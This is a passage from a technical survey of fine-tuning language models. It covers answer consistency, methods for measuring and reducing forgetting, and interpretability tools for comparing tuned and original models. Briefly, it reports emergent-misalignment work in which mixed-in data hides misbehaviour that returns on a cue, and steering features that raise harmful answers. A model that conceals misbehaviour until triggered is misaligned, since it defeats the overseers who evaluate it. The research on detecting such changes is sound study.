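In a smaller test, Graham and colleagues compared how much answers vary when a question is repeated with how much they vary when it is reworded. They asked 20 factual questions neutrally and in two other framings, such as offering a tip or making a threat. They then split the total entropy of the answers into the average entropy within one framing and the extra entropy from pooling all three. Wherever answers varied appreciably, the entropy within one framing was several times the extra entropy, so framing accounted for little of the variation.

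### Can consistency be trained in?

The simplest approach is to vary the instruction during training. The shop could write 20 versions of its instruction and draw one at random for each message. The correct label doesn't depend on the version, so relying on particular wording doesn't help the model predict it. PAFT, one of the methods Choi reviews, varies prompts this way. This approach needs no new labels, but it doesn't prepare the sorter for the many ways customers phrase a complaint.

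*Paraphrase-aware tuning* applies the same idea to the messages by adding reworded copies with the original labels. This works only if the labels are still correct. Adding the "still waiting" message as a refund request would train the shop's sorter to label complaints as refund requests. In an early example, *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification* (2019) tested whether BERT could tell if two questions meant the same thing. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.3% on the original pairs to 24.1% on modified ones. After further training in which about 10% of the examples were modified, BERT was much more accurate on modified pairs and lost little accuracy on the originals. The same procedure produced the modified pairs for both training and testing, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of rewording.

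A *consistency loss* penalises disagreement directly. Training compares the model's output probabilities for two wordings of the same input and adds the difference to the usual loss:

total loss = error on the correct label + λ × difference between the two outputs

The second term doesn't depend on which label is correct, so two identical wrong answers incur no penalty. If λ is too large, or if training drops the first term, a model can become more consistent but less accurate, as one did on the WiC test described earlier. A strong penalty could also teach the shop's sorter to ignore small changes that matter, such as adding or removing "don't", so the shop should repeat its directional tests after this kind of training.

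CoIN, which Choi also reviews, uses a contrastive version of the idea. It trains a model to bring its internal representations of equivalent instructions closer together and to move those of instructions with different meanings further apart. Separating different instructions helps keep the model from treating all instructions alike.

Lowering the response weight, as Chatterjee and colleagues did, requires no paraphrases but can affect other abilities. In their experiments, weights below 0.4 were best for following precise instructions in 9 of 15 model-dataset pairs, while weights of 0.6 or more were best for conversation in 18 of 30 cases. They recommend a moderate weight and report an average gain of about 6.55% over the usual objective across five benchmarks. The true gain is probably smaller, because they picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmark results.

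Graham and colleagues tried to reduce contradictions by changing the training data. Adding reasoning to the training answers lowered entropy by 0.16 to 0.33 nats in three models. It also raised the insecure-code model's mathematics score from 78% to 93%, so some of the improvement may come from recovered ability. But the Hitler model, which had lost no mathematical ability, also improved. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples brought the two economics models back to GPT-4.1's level of consistency. This is promising, but they tested only those two models, which may look more consistent because they learned less of the political slant. Earlier experiments on emergent misalignment also found that mixed-in data can hide misbehaviour that returns when a prompt contains the right cue.

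None of these studies compares the methods on the same starting model, so we can't rank them. Varied instructions are a sensible first choice for the shop because they are easy to produce and unlikely to introduce wrong labels.

### What would reconcile the results

The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that fine-tuning changes how much a model relies on each part of its input. Each of Choi's training runs used one instruction throughout, so the instruction carried no information about which passages were relevant, and the model could learn to rely on it less when judging them. In financial sentences, the wording is informative. For example, "fell" usually accompanies bad news, so training teaches a model to react to it, even in the few sentences where the news is good. A single sorter could therefore become less sensitive to the wording of the shop's instruction and more sensitive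 to the wording of customers' messages.

The effect of fine-tuning on consistency also depends on how capable the model was beforehand and on what the test covers. A small model that can barely follow an instruction has much to gain from examples of the task, while a strong assistant may already be consistent enough to have little room for improvement. Choi tested models on the task they had trained for, but most of Graham and colleagues' questions were unrelated to the training data, and a model could improve on its task while becoming erratic on others.

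Researchers could test these explanations together by tuning a strong assistant on a benign, narrow task with several seeds. They would then test the original assistant and every tuned checkpoint with reworded instructions, ordinary paraphrases of the content, and repeated questions both on the task and outside it. They would also search for the most misleading paraphrases separately for each model. If the explanations are right, the same tuned checkpoints should be steadier than the original under reworded instructions but more fragile under paraphrases that change telling words such as "fell". If their answers to unrelated questions stayed as consistent as before, the contradictions that Graham and colleagues found would probably come from the content of the training data rather than from its narrowness.

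## How is retention measured, and does a new skill have to cost old ones?

Evaluators measure retention by running the starting model and the tuned checkpoint through the same tests of abilities outside the target task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, summarise the result as the difference between two averages:

retention change = average score on earlier abilities after tuning − average score before

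A retention change of −5 means that the model lost five percentage points on average. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, instead calculate a mean decline that counts only the losses:

mean decline = average over the benchmarks of max(0, score before − score after)

Here max(0, …) clips every gain to zero, so a better score in mathematics can't make up for a worse one in coding. They also report the largest decline on any single benchmark.

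### How each summary can mislead

Suppose the shop wants its assistant to keep five earlier abilities and compares three checkpoints. The numbers are changes in percentage points, and those for checkpoint C are due only to chance.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −30 | −6 | +4 |
| Mathematics | +8 | −6 | −4 |
| Coding | +7 | −6 | +3 |
| General knowledge | +8 | −6 | −3 |
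| Translation | +7 | −6 | 0 |
| **Retention change** | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| **Mean decline** | 6 | 6 | 1.4 |
| **Largest decline** | 30 | 6 | 4 |

The retention change is the same for A and C, although A has become much worse at following instructions. The mean decline is the same for A and B. The largest decline distinguishes A from the other two, but it barely distinguishes B, which got worse at everything, from C, which lost nothing. An evaluator needs all three numbers, and preferably the individual scores too.

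Shi and colleagues' published scores include a real case like A. After LoRA training on biomedical facts, Qwen3-4B's score on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, fell from 59% to 17%. The retention change was only −7 because three other scores rose.

Clipping can turn noise into apparent forgetting, as it did in the 1.4 points for checkpoint C. It keeps the chance errors that lower a score and discards those that raise one, so they no longer cancel. If a model has lost nothing and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected decline after clipping is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. For example, if tuning turns about ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right on a 100-question benchmark, purely by chance, σ is about 4.5 points and the measured forgetting will average 1.8 points. More benchmarks of the same size would make the retention change more precise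 but would not remove this bias. They would also tend to raise the largest decline, because an unlucky result on at least one benchmark becomes more likely.

Item-level comparisons show how many individual answers changed, which a total score does not. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, models tuned with the best method that Shi and colleagues tested gave 1,143 correct answers in total, compared with 1,154 for the starting models. The tuned models got roughly 155 of the original 1,154 wrong, but made up for most of these losses on questions that the starting models had missed. Some of those 155 original answers were probably lucky, so evaluators should count items gained as well as items lost.

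A list of the items lost in one training run will only partly carry over to another. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers and recorded a *forgetting event* whenever a model classified a training image correctly after one pass through the data and incorrectly after the next. They note that this differs from forgetting an earlier task, but comparing runs with different seeds would test repeatability in both cases. They estimated how quickly the models lost each image and found rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 between seeds. Under 1% of the images showed a steady decline, so an image misclassified at one checkpoint may well be classified correctly at the next.

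Very small models score close to chance on most benchmarks, so measuring their retention requires something other than accuracy. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) uses *loss on earlier data*, the model's average prediction error on held-out text from an earlier stage of training. In one experiment, models with 135 million parameters were trained on general web text, then on text about music, and finally on chemistry. Some had also seen music text during the first stage. All the models predicted music text about equally well after the second stage, but those with the early exposure predicted it better after the chemistry stage. Two models with equal scores before fine-tuning can therefore differ in how much they retain after the same fine-tuning.

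Loss on earlier data suits developers who trained the model themselves, but a team that downloads a model rarely has that data. This loss also measures how well the model predicts text it didn't write, which may stay much the same even if the model's own answers have changed.

### Lost knowledge or a changed way of answering?

Shi and colleagues studied this difference by teaching new facts to three instruction-tuned models: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. One set of 9,600 questions and answers came from technical documents, mainly on energy and engineering. The other came from biomedical articles published after all three models were released. They tuned each model separately on each set, which gave six cases. To measure learning, they asked 512 reworded questions about the facts and accepted an answer if at least two of three judge models found the core facts in it.

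Standard fine-tuning taught the facts but damaged much else. The changes below are averages over the six cases, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | How it is scored | Change in accuracy | Median length of answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | Written answer | −44.9 | 190 → 20 words |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Written answer | −28.0 | 242 → 42 words |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | Written answer | −36.0 | 122 → 54 words |
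| HumanEval+ (programming) | Written answer | −30.5 | 46 → 23 words |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Likelihood of each option | −0.4 | No written answer |

Scores on the four benchmarks with generative scoring fell by 35 points on average, while the score on MMLU, which uses likelihood scoring, barely changed. An evaluator who tested retention only with MMLU would have reported almost no forgetting.

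The models had apparently learned to answer briefly. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the starting models' answers to general instructions. In one IFEval test, the user asks for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. Before tuning, SmolLM3 wrote a 155-word letter. After tuning on the biomedical facts, it replied "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which isn't a letter and starts with a capital. Instructions about length account for only a small part of the damage. The pass rate fell by 11 points on these and by at least 55 on instructions about format, required content, or how to begin and end.

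Much of the loss on BIG-Bench Hard came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read, whose share rose from 6% to 45% after tuning. But accuracy among the readable answers also fell, from 76% to 64%. The format therefore probably doesn't explain the whole loss, unless the questions with readable answers were harder than the others.

The contrast with MMLU suggests that the models kept most of their knowledge and changed how they answered. It doesn't prove this, because MMLU differs from the other four benchmarks in both content and scoring. A model could lose the ability to reason through a long problem and still recognise facts. Joshi and colleagues found a similar gap when they tuned a larger model with a very high learning rate, with generative benchmarks falling by 20 to 49 points and likelihood benchmarks by 3 to 8. They suggest testing the same abilities in both formats, which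 would separate the two explanations much better.

### Replaying the model's own answers

If the problem is a changed way of answering, reminding the model of its old way during training should help. The method that Shi and colleagues propose, InstructReplay, does this in three steps:

1. Before tuning, the starting model answers 9,600 general instructions, and the program saves the answers.
2. Each training step combines 32 of the new questions with 32 of the saved answers.
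3. A penalty keeps the tuned model's word probabilities on the saved answers close to those of the starting model.

The penalty uses the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

total loss = error on the new answers + 0.25 × KL divergence on the saved answers

The mean decline fell from 28.1 points under standard fine-tuning to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts equally well. Several variants show which part of the method mattered:

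| What the model rehearses | Gain on new facts | Mean decline | IFEval answer length, compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard fine-tuning) | 15.2 | 28.1 | 11% |
| Its old probabilities on the new answers | 14.0 | 20.6 | 19% |
| Text it once generated without any prompt | 15.6 | 9.2 | 62% |
| Answers to general instructions from a dataset | 15.7 | 7.5 | 74% |
| Its own answers to those instructions, word by word | 15.0 | 3.1 | 82% |
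| Its own answers, with full probabilities (InstructReplay) | 15.5 | 2.4 | 85% |

The largest improvements came from rehearsing in a more suitable context. Constraining the model on the new, short answers did little to protect its long ones, although this variant also applied the penalty to only about a tenth as many words. Rehearsing the dataset's answers led to more than twice as much forgetting as rehearsing the model's own answers under the same kind of loss.

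Length alone doesn't explain the results. Models that rehearsed the dataset's answers still wrote full-length mathematics solutions but lost 4.3 points on MATH-500. In SmolLM3, this variant also lowered MMLU by 18.2 points in one domain and 12.3 in the other, so likelihood scores can fall sharply too. Shi and colleagues suspected odd formatting in the dataset and removed part of it, but MMLU did not recover, and they leave the cause open.

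Clipping may account for part of InstructReplay's remaining 2.4-point decline. The corresponding retention change, which also counts gains, is −1.2, about half as large. For standard fine-tuning, the two measures are almost equal in size (28.1 and −28.0) because nearly every change was a loss.

The saved instructions covered mathematics, coding, academic questions, translation and following instructions, which are mostly the same abilities the benchmarks test. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the method protects anything outside that list, such as safety behaviour or work with long documents. All three models were small, and training lasted only 300 steps.

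### Does on-policy training forget less?

A training method can forget less simply because it learns less, as STM did in the experiment on invented authors. Biderman and colleagues stated this problem in the title of a 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. The results from Shi and colleagues show the same pattern. LoRA gained 5.1 points on the new facts with a mean decline of 13.7, while standard fine-tuning gained 15.2 with a mean decline of 28.1. LoRA lost more for each point gained (2.7 points compared with 1.8), but Shi and colleagues ran each method at only one learning rate, so other settings could reverse this.

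In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under SFT and under reinforcement learning when they learn a new task equally well. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, an on-policy method that favours answers scoring above the average of several attempts at the same question. They trained dozens of checkpoints with each method, at different settings, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. A fourth task taught a robot model to pick up a can. For each method, they kept only the checkpoints that no other checkpoint could beat on the new task without forgetting more. Among these, GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on earlier ones. SFT reached similar scores only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

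Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own answers, which already have a fairly high probability under that model. SFT may train on example answers that the model would almost never have generated.

They illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd. It outputs a digit, and any even digit counts as correct for an even image. The table below uses invented numbers for an image of a 4. Its last column gives the KL divergence from the starting model, Σ p₀(y) ln(p₀(y)/p(y)), where p₀ and p are the probabilities before and after tuning and the sum runs over the possible answers.

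| | "4" | "2" | Any odd digit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After learning from its own correct answers | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
| After learning from the label "2" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Both tuned models are right 99% of the time, but the second has moved much further from where it started.

In the real digit experiment, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. One curve fitted the results from both training methods. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes did not consistently predict forgetting.

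Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would keep the digit network as close as possible to its starting point and used those labels for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers written by a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between new and old skills. So in their account, staying close to the starting model protects earlier abilities, and on-policy training is one way to stay close.

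Howard Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Retaining by Doing* that on-policy data reduces forgetting. Joshi and colleagues reran several of the paper's experiments with Llama models and reproduced the large gap between SFT and GRPO. They then lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update. Each cell below gives the gain on the new task followed by the change in retention.

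| Model and new task | SFT, settings based on the original | SFT, lower settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared without any on-policy training. GRPO still retained more in the 1B model, and it might do better if it were tuned too, since Joshi and colleagues ran it at one setting per experiment.

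The same thing happened when Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned to use software tools. One SFT setting scored 67.35% on the new task but lowered the average on earlier abilities from 64.97% to 54.26%. Another scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the earlier abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. A team that chose its checkpoint by target accuracy would have accepted the larger loss in earlier abilities for one more correct answer.

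This doesn't fully answer *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues had already compared the best trade-offs across many settings. But their language models were smaller, at three billion parameters, and they may not have tried the settings that change a model least. The two results may also be compatible. Smaller updates probably keep a model closer to its starting point, and if so, low learning rates and on-policy training would work for the same reason. Measuring the KL divergence in Joshi and colleagues' experiments would test this.

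A low learning rate may not be enough for every kind of data either. In the InstructReplay experiments, standard fine-tuning caused a 28-point decline at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same rate as in the gentle tool-use setting. The InstructReplay models were smaller and the training schedules differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But very short training answers could plausibly change a model's style even when each update is small.

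### Choosing a checkpoint by two scores

Joshi and colleagues propose two rules for choosing training settings. The first maximises a joint score:

joint score = gain on the new task + retention change

The second rule sets a *forgetting budget*, the largest loss of earlier abilities that the team will accept, and picks the setting with the biggest gain among those within it. They apply both rules to a validation set and report results on separate test questions, except for tool use, where the test was too small to divide.

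For example, when Qwen2.5-7B learned chemistry questions with SFT, the checkpoint with the best target accuracy gained 36.8 points on the target and lost 8.5 on old skills, for a joint score of 28.3. The checkpoint with the best joint score gained 34.6 and lost 1.4, for a score of 33.2. Limiting the loss to two points also led to a checkpoint with a gain of 34.6.

The joint score gives a one-point gain on the new task the same weight as a one-point average loss across earlier abilities. If one of nine earlier abilities falls by nine points and the others stay the same, the score drops by only one point, so a two-point gain on the new task would outweigh the loss. Shi and colleagues use a similar score but subtract the mean decline, so that gains on some earlier abilities can't offset losses on others. They also tested how much their conclusion depended on weighting learning and forgetting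 equally. InstructReplay stayed ahead of the seven established methods in all six cases as long as a point of forgetting counted for more than 0.31 of a point of learning.

A budget doesn't require weighting the two scores against each other, but a small change in the limit can change the choice. Joshi and colleagues used both rules to compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that also learns from example answers. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model that can see the example answer guides each word. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points.

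| New task and method | Chosen by joint score: gain, loss | Best gain, budget of 2 | Best gain, budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, SFT | 34.6, 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 37.0, 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use, SFT | 28.5, 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 28.5, 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar examination, SFT | 23.3, 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar examination, SDFT | 26.7, 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

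SDFT and SFT performed about equally well on chemistry and tool use. SDFT was clearly better on US bar exam questions, gaining 18.5 points with a three-point budget, compared with 7.3 for SFT. Among the checkpoints chosen by joint score, mathematics scores fell by about 19 points after SFT and 2 after SDFT, but instruction-following scores fell by about 23 after either. SDFT's advantage also appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model.

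Two details make the size of that advantage uncertain. SDFT has an extra setting, so Joshi and colleagues tried 42 combinations for it and 21 for SFT, which gave SDFT a better chance of a good result. Many of the bar questions in the test were also rewordings of training questions, so the gains partly reflect memorization. Still, the on-policy method generally tolerated a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe, and when forgetting was severe, it usually lost less, but it cost about 1.3 times as much, including evaluation. A model can therefore learn tasks like chemistry and tool use without forgetting much, but none of the settings they tried taught the bar questions well with negligible forgetting.

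### Which earlier abilities to test

Joshi and colleagues tested nine abilities: coding, following instructions, truthfulness, general knowledge, common sense, working out what pronouns refer to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and refusal of harmful requests. Running all nine tests on every candidate checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Scores on most of the tests rose and fell together, so the researchers tried to find three that could replace the full set.

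Of the 84 possible sets of three benchmarks, 23 would have led to the same settings as the full set on the chemistry task, for both SFT and SDFT. One with a broad mix (MMLU for general knowledge, MATH for mathematics and WildGuardTest for refusals) was then picked and tested on tool use and the bar examination, where it led to the same settings as the full set every time. Eleven of the other 22 did too, and using any of the rest lowered the joint score by at most 1.4 points on either task.

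The three benchmarks are less reliable for estimating how much a model forgot than for choosing between settings. In the SDFT checkpoint chosen for the bar examination, scores fell by an average of 2.9 points on the three benchmarks and 5.4 on the full set. The difference came largely from the instruction-following score, which fell by 23 points and isn't among the three. A team willing to lose up to three points would have accepted this checkpoint based on the three benchmarks, even though the loss on the full set exceeded that limit.

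Even the full set can't show whether the model has kept an ability that nobody tested, such as writing in Polish. To save compute, the shop could use three benchmarks to discard poor settings, then run every test that matters for its product on the few remaining checkpoints. If the assistant will draft replies, some of those tests should score whole written answers.

Training fewer candidates also saves money. Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest batch size and a mid-range learning rate, then trying lower rates if the model loses more than two points on earlier abilities and higher rates if it doesn't. Replaying this search on their SFT results took four settings per task instead of 21. It found the best joint score for chemistry and for tool use, but fell 2.7 points short of the best on the bar exam.

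A warning during training would be better still, because it would need no tests of earlier abilities. Joshi and colleagues tracked the loss on the new task and how far the weights had moved, measured in several ways. Neither differed noticeably between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it. This isn't surprising for the training loss, which covers only the new task. Distance is a poor guide, probably because it ignores direction, and a small change to the weights behind an ability can do more harm than a large change elsewhere. The KL divergence on the new task is more promising, since a team can calculate it during training without any earlier data, but Joshi and colleagues don't report whether it would have identified their worst runs.

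## What can be learned by looking inside a fine-tuned model?

The tests described so far evaluate a model by its outputs. Researchers can also study the calculations that produce those outputs, which is called *interpretability*. In a profile, the word can refer to three separate questions, each measured in a different way. The results in the last column are invented.

| Question | Measurement | Possible entry in the shop's profile |
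|---|---|---|
| Can evaluators tell what fine-tuning changed? | Compare the activations or weights of the two models | An investigator who had not seen the training data identified its topic in 9 of 10 attempts |
| Does the model reach its answers by a suitable mechanism? | Replace or remove parts of the calculation and see whether the answer changes | Blocking the parts that respond to exclamation marks changes 30% of "complaint" labels |
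| Has the model become easier or harder to analyse? | Find the smallest circuit that still produces the behaviour, in each model and at similar accuracy | 400 connections before tuning, 200 after |

A *circuit* is a small set of model components that causally produces a given behaviour. A good result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. For example, the shop's sorter could have a tiny, easily analysed circuit that only detects exclamation marks.

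Most of the methods below work with *activations*. A language model breaks text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation, and the next layer takes these lists as input.

### Comparing the two models on the same text

Fine-tuning normally keeps the number and size of the layers, so evaluators can run the same text through both models and subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 33 narrowly tuned models. The difference revealed the training topic even on unrelated text. Their method has four steps:

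1. Run 10,000 passages of general web text through both models.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the starting model's middle-layer activation from the tuned model's, and average the result over all passages. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to one passage and leaves the constant part of the shift.
3. Translate the average difference into words. The *logit lens* treats it as though it came from the last layer and finds the words it would make most probable. *Patchscope* inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and records which token the model produces.
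4. Add a multiple of the difference to the tuned model's activations while it writes. This is *steering*, and it exaggerates whatever the difference represents.

For a model tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

In a test of the method, an agent running on GPT-5 received the word lists and steered texts and could also put five questions to both models. A grader model, given the true training objective, scored the agent's description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right topic. The agent scored at least 2 for 91% of the models. Without the activation results, the best agent did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to recover, and the agent scored 4 or more for 30% of the models with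 the activation results and 1% without them.

These traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a constant shift towards cake lowers the training error. To test this, Minder and colleagues used the starting model's value to replace only the part of the tuned model's activation that lay along the average difference. Prediction error rose on the training text in all three models tested and fell on general text in two of them.

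Mixing general text into the training data weakened the traces. Even a tenth as much general text as training text made a large difference, and with equal amounts no agent averaged above 2. Mixing also clearly reduced how well one model learned the intended facts. Broad tuning, such as that used to produce a chat assistant, left little or no trace. A readable trace is therefore good evidence about the training data, but finding no trace is weak evidence that nothing important changed.

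The shop would learn little from the method because it already knows what it trained its sorter on. The method would be more useful if the shop had bought a tuned sorter and wanted to check for anything the seller had not mentioned.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) scores the trace by the share of decoded words that a judge model rates as relevant to the training objective. An auditor would want a high score, but the paper aims for a low one because it builds test models for others to investigate, and an obvious trace would make that too easy. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that the interpretability of such test models depends strongly on the training method, so a detection rate from one set of models may not apply to another.

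Newer tools are meant to translate the difference into words more accurately. The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same way as the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant that first estimates how the difference would change the last layer and then decodes that estimate. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a method for describing the difference in ordinary language.

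### Describing the change with sparse features

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) gives a more detailed description. It is a small network that re-expresses an activation as a sum of *features*, each of which has a fixed direction and a variable strength. Training minimises:

loss = error in rebuilding the activation + α × total strength of the features

The second term pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

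Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used SAEs trained on Gemma 3 1B IT, a one-billion-parameter model, to compare it with versions fine-tuned on one task each. The table shows the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) between activations before and after tuning, first as raw values and then as SAE feature strengths.

| Training task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, features |
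|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the raw activations hide a large change in meaning. This is possible. For example, if an activation has only two numbers and changes from (100, 3) to (100, −3), the second number changes sign, but the cosine similarity is still 0.998 because the first number is much larger.

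An SAE can also magnify small changes. The SAEs in this study record a feature as zero whenever its strength is below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a fall in strength from 1.1 to 0.9 would be recorded as a fall to zero. The raw figures may therefore understate the change and the feature figures overstate it. A useful control would measure how far feature similarity falls after random changes of the same size.

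The study also suggests that safety training, unlike other tasks, mainly changes early layers, because it flipped 30 features between active and inactive at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the analysis kept ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these totals only mean that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. In the table, safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did. The finding that tuning disturbs unrelated features rests on similarly small numbers. After mathematics training, five of the ten features listed at layer 7 concerned unrelated subjects.

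An SAE trained only on the starting model may have no feature for something new in the tuned one. A *crosscoder* deals with this by learning one set of features for both models, with a separate direction for each model. The lengths of the two directions show which model a feature belongs to:

ratio = length in the tuned model / (length in the starting model + length in the tuned model)

A ratio of 0.5 means both models share the feature equally, and a ratio near 1 means it exists mainly in the tuned model. But the ratio can mislead. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that some features that seemed to exist only in a chat-tuned model were products of the crosscoder's training loss.

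Narrow tuning changes so little that an ordinary crosscoder uses nearly all its capacity on what the original and tuned models have in common. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and allowed only unshared features to help with that prediction. They then steered the models with the features whose ratios stood out most. In all ten of their narrowly tuned models, at least one of these features affected the behaviour that tuning had introduced, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder they tried. In models tuned on bad advice, one feature raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers and another controlled refusals.

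Such an intensive search for differences might produce false positives. Kassem and colleagues checked for them by comparing two identical copies of a model. Every ratio was within 0.01 of 0.5, and no feature had a systematic effect on behaviour.

### Did tuning remove an ability or cover it up?

When a model fails a retention test, its activations may show whether the information it needs is still there. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Suppose the shop's tuned assistant no longer answers in French. The shop could run 1,000 English and French messages through it, train a probe on some of the activations to tell the languages apart, and test the probe on the rest. If the probe works as well as one trained on the starting model's activations, the tuned assistant still represents the difference between the languages,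 though this doesn't prove that it could still write French.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used probes in an early test of how fine-tuning affects a model's existing abilities. They trained small transformers to count letters, then fine-tuned them to count b's instead of a's. In some fine-tuning sets, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

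Models tuned on such data at a low learning rate became worse at counting a's. But removing 5 to 15 neurons revived the ability, and probes could still recover the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues call the small calculation that fine-tuning adds a *wrapper*. A higher learning rate sometimes did more lasting damage, which fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that lower rates reduce forgetting.

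They then took small models that write children's stories and tuned them to stop including plot twists. Afterward, two of these models put twists in 12% of their stories, the same as a control model that had never been trained on twists. After 30 steps of retraining, they reached 56% and 44%, while the control reached 31%. The tuned models relearned the skill faster, so tuning had not fully removed it. Safety training may also be a wrapper, which would help explain why harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals.

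Later research on larger models broadly supports this picture. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies that found SFT mostly changes words that carry style, and alters a model's confidence in its answers more than where the model stores facts. The InstructReplay results also fit, since the tuned models kept most of their general knowledge but answered too briefly.

Steering gives more ambiguous support. When Kassem and colleagues added features from models tuned on bad advice to the starting models, the starting models gave harmful answers too. They infer that the ability was already there but inactive. But steering also made a starting model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a false claim from the tuning data that it had rejected without steering. Researchers made up this claim later, so the starting model is very unlikely to have contained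 it already. Steering can therefore add new content as well as activate existing abilities.

### Patching a component in or out

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. *Activation patching* directly tests whether the model uses the information by replacing part of the calculation. The method requires two inputs that differ in one respect and get different answers.

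Suppose the sorter labels "My kettle arrived broken!" as a complaint and "My kettle arrived broken." as a technical fault. The shop subtracts the sorter's score for "technical fault" from its score for "complaint" and gets +3 with the exclamation mark and −1 without it, so the mark raises the difference by 4 points. Suppose also that components A and B both detect the mark, and that component C pushes the sorter towards "complaint" if it gets a signal from either.

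The shop saves every component's activation on both messages and runs two tests:

- **Sufficiency:** It runs the message without the mark but inserts a component's activation from the message with the mark. The later components then recalculate as usual. The share of the effect restored is (new score + 1) / 4.
- **Necessity:** It runs the message with the mark but inserts the component's activation from the message without it. The share of the effect lost is (3 − new score) / 4.

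| Component replaced | Sufficiency test: new score | Effect restored | Necessity test: new score | Effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 100% | +3 | 0% |
| B | +3 | 100% | +3 | 0% |
| C | +3 | 100% | −1 | 100% |
| A and B together | +3 | 100% | −1 | 100% |

A is sufficient but not necessary, because B does the same job. If the shop tested only whether single components were necessary, it would wrongly conclude that A and B played no part in the shortcut. It might also remove A and expect the shortcut to disappear if it ran only the sufficiency test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often make a similar mistake by describing a sufficient set of components as *the* mechanism when others might work equally well.

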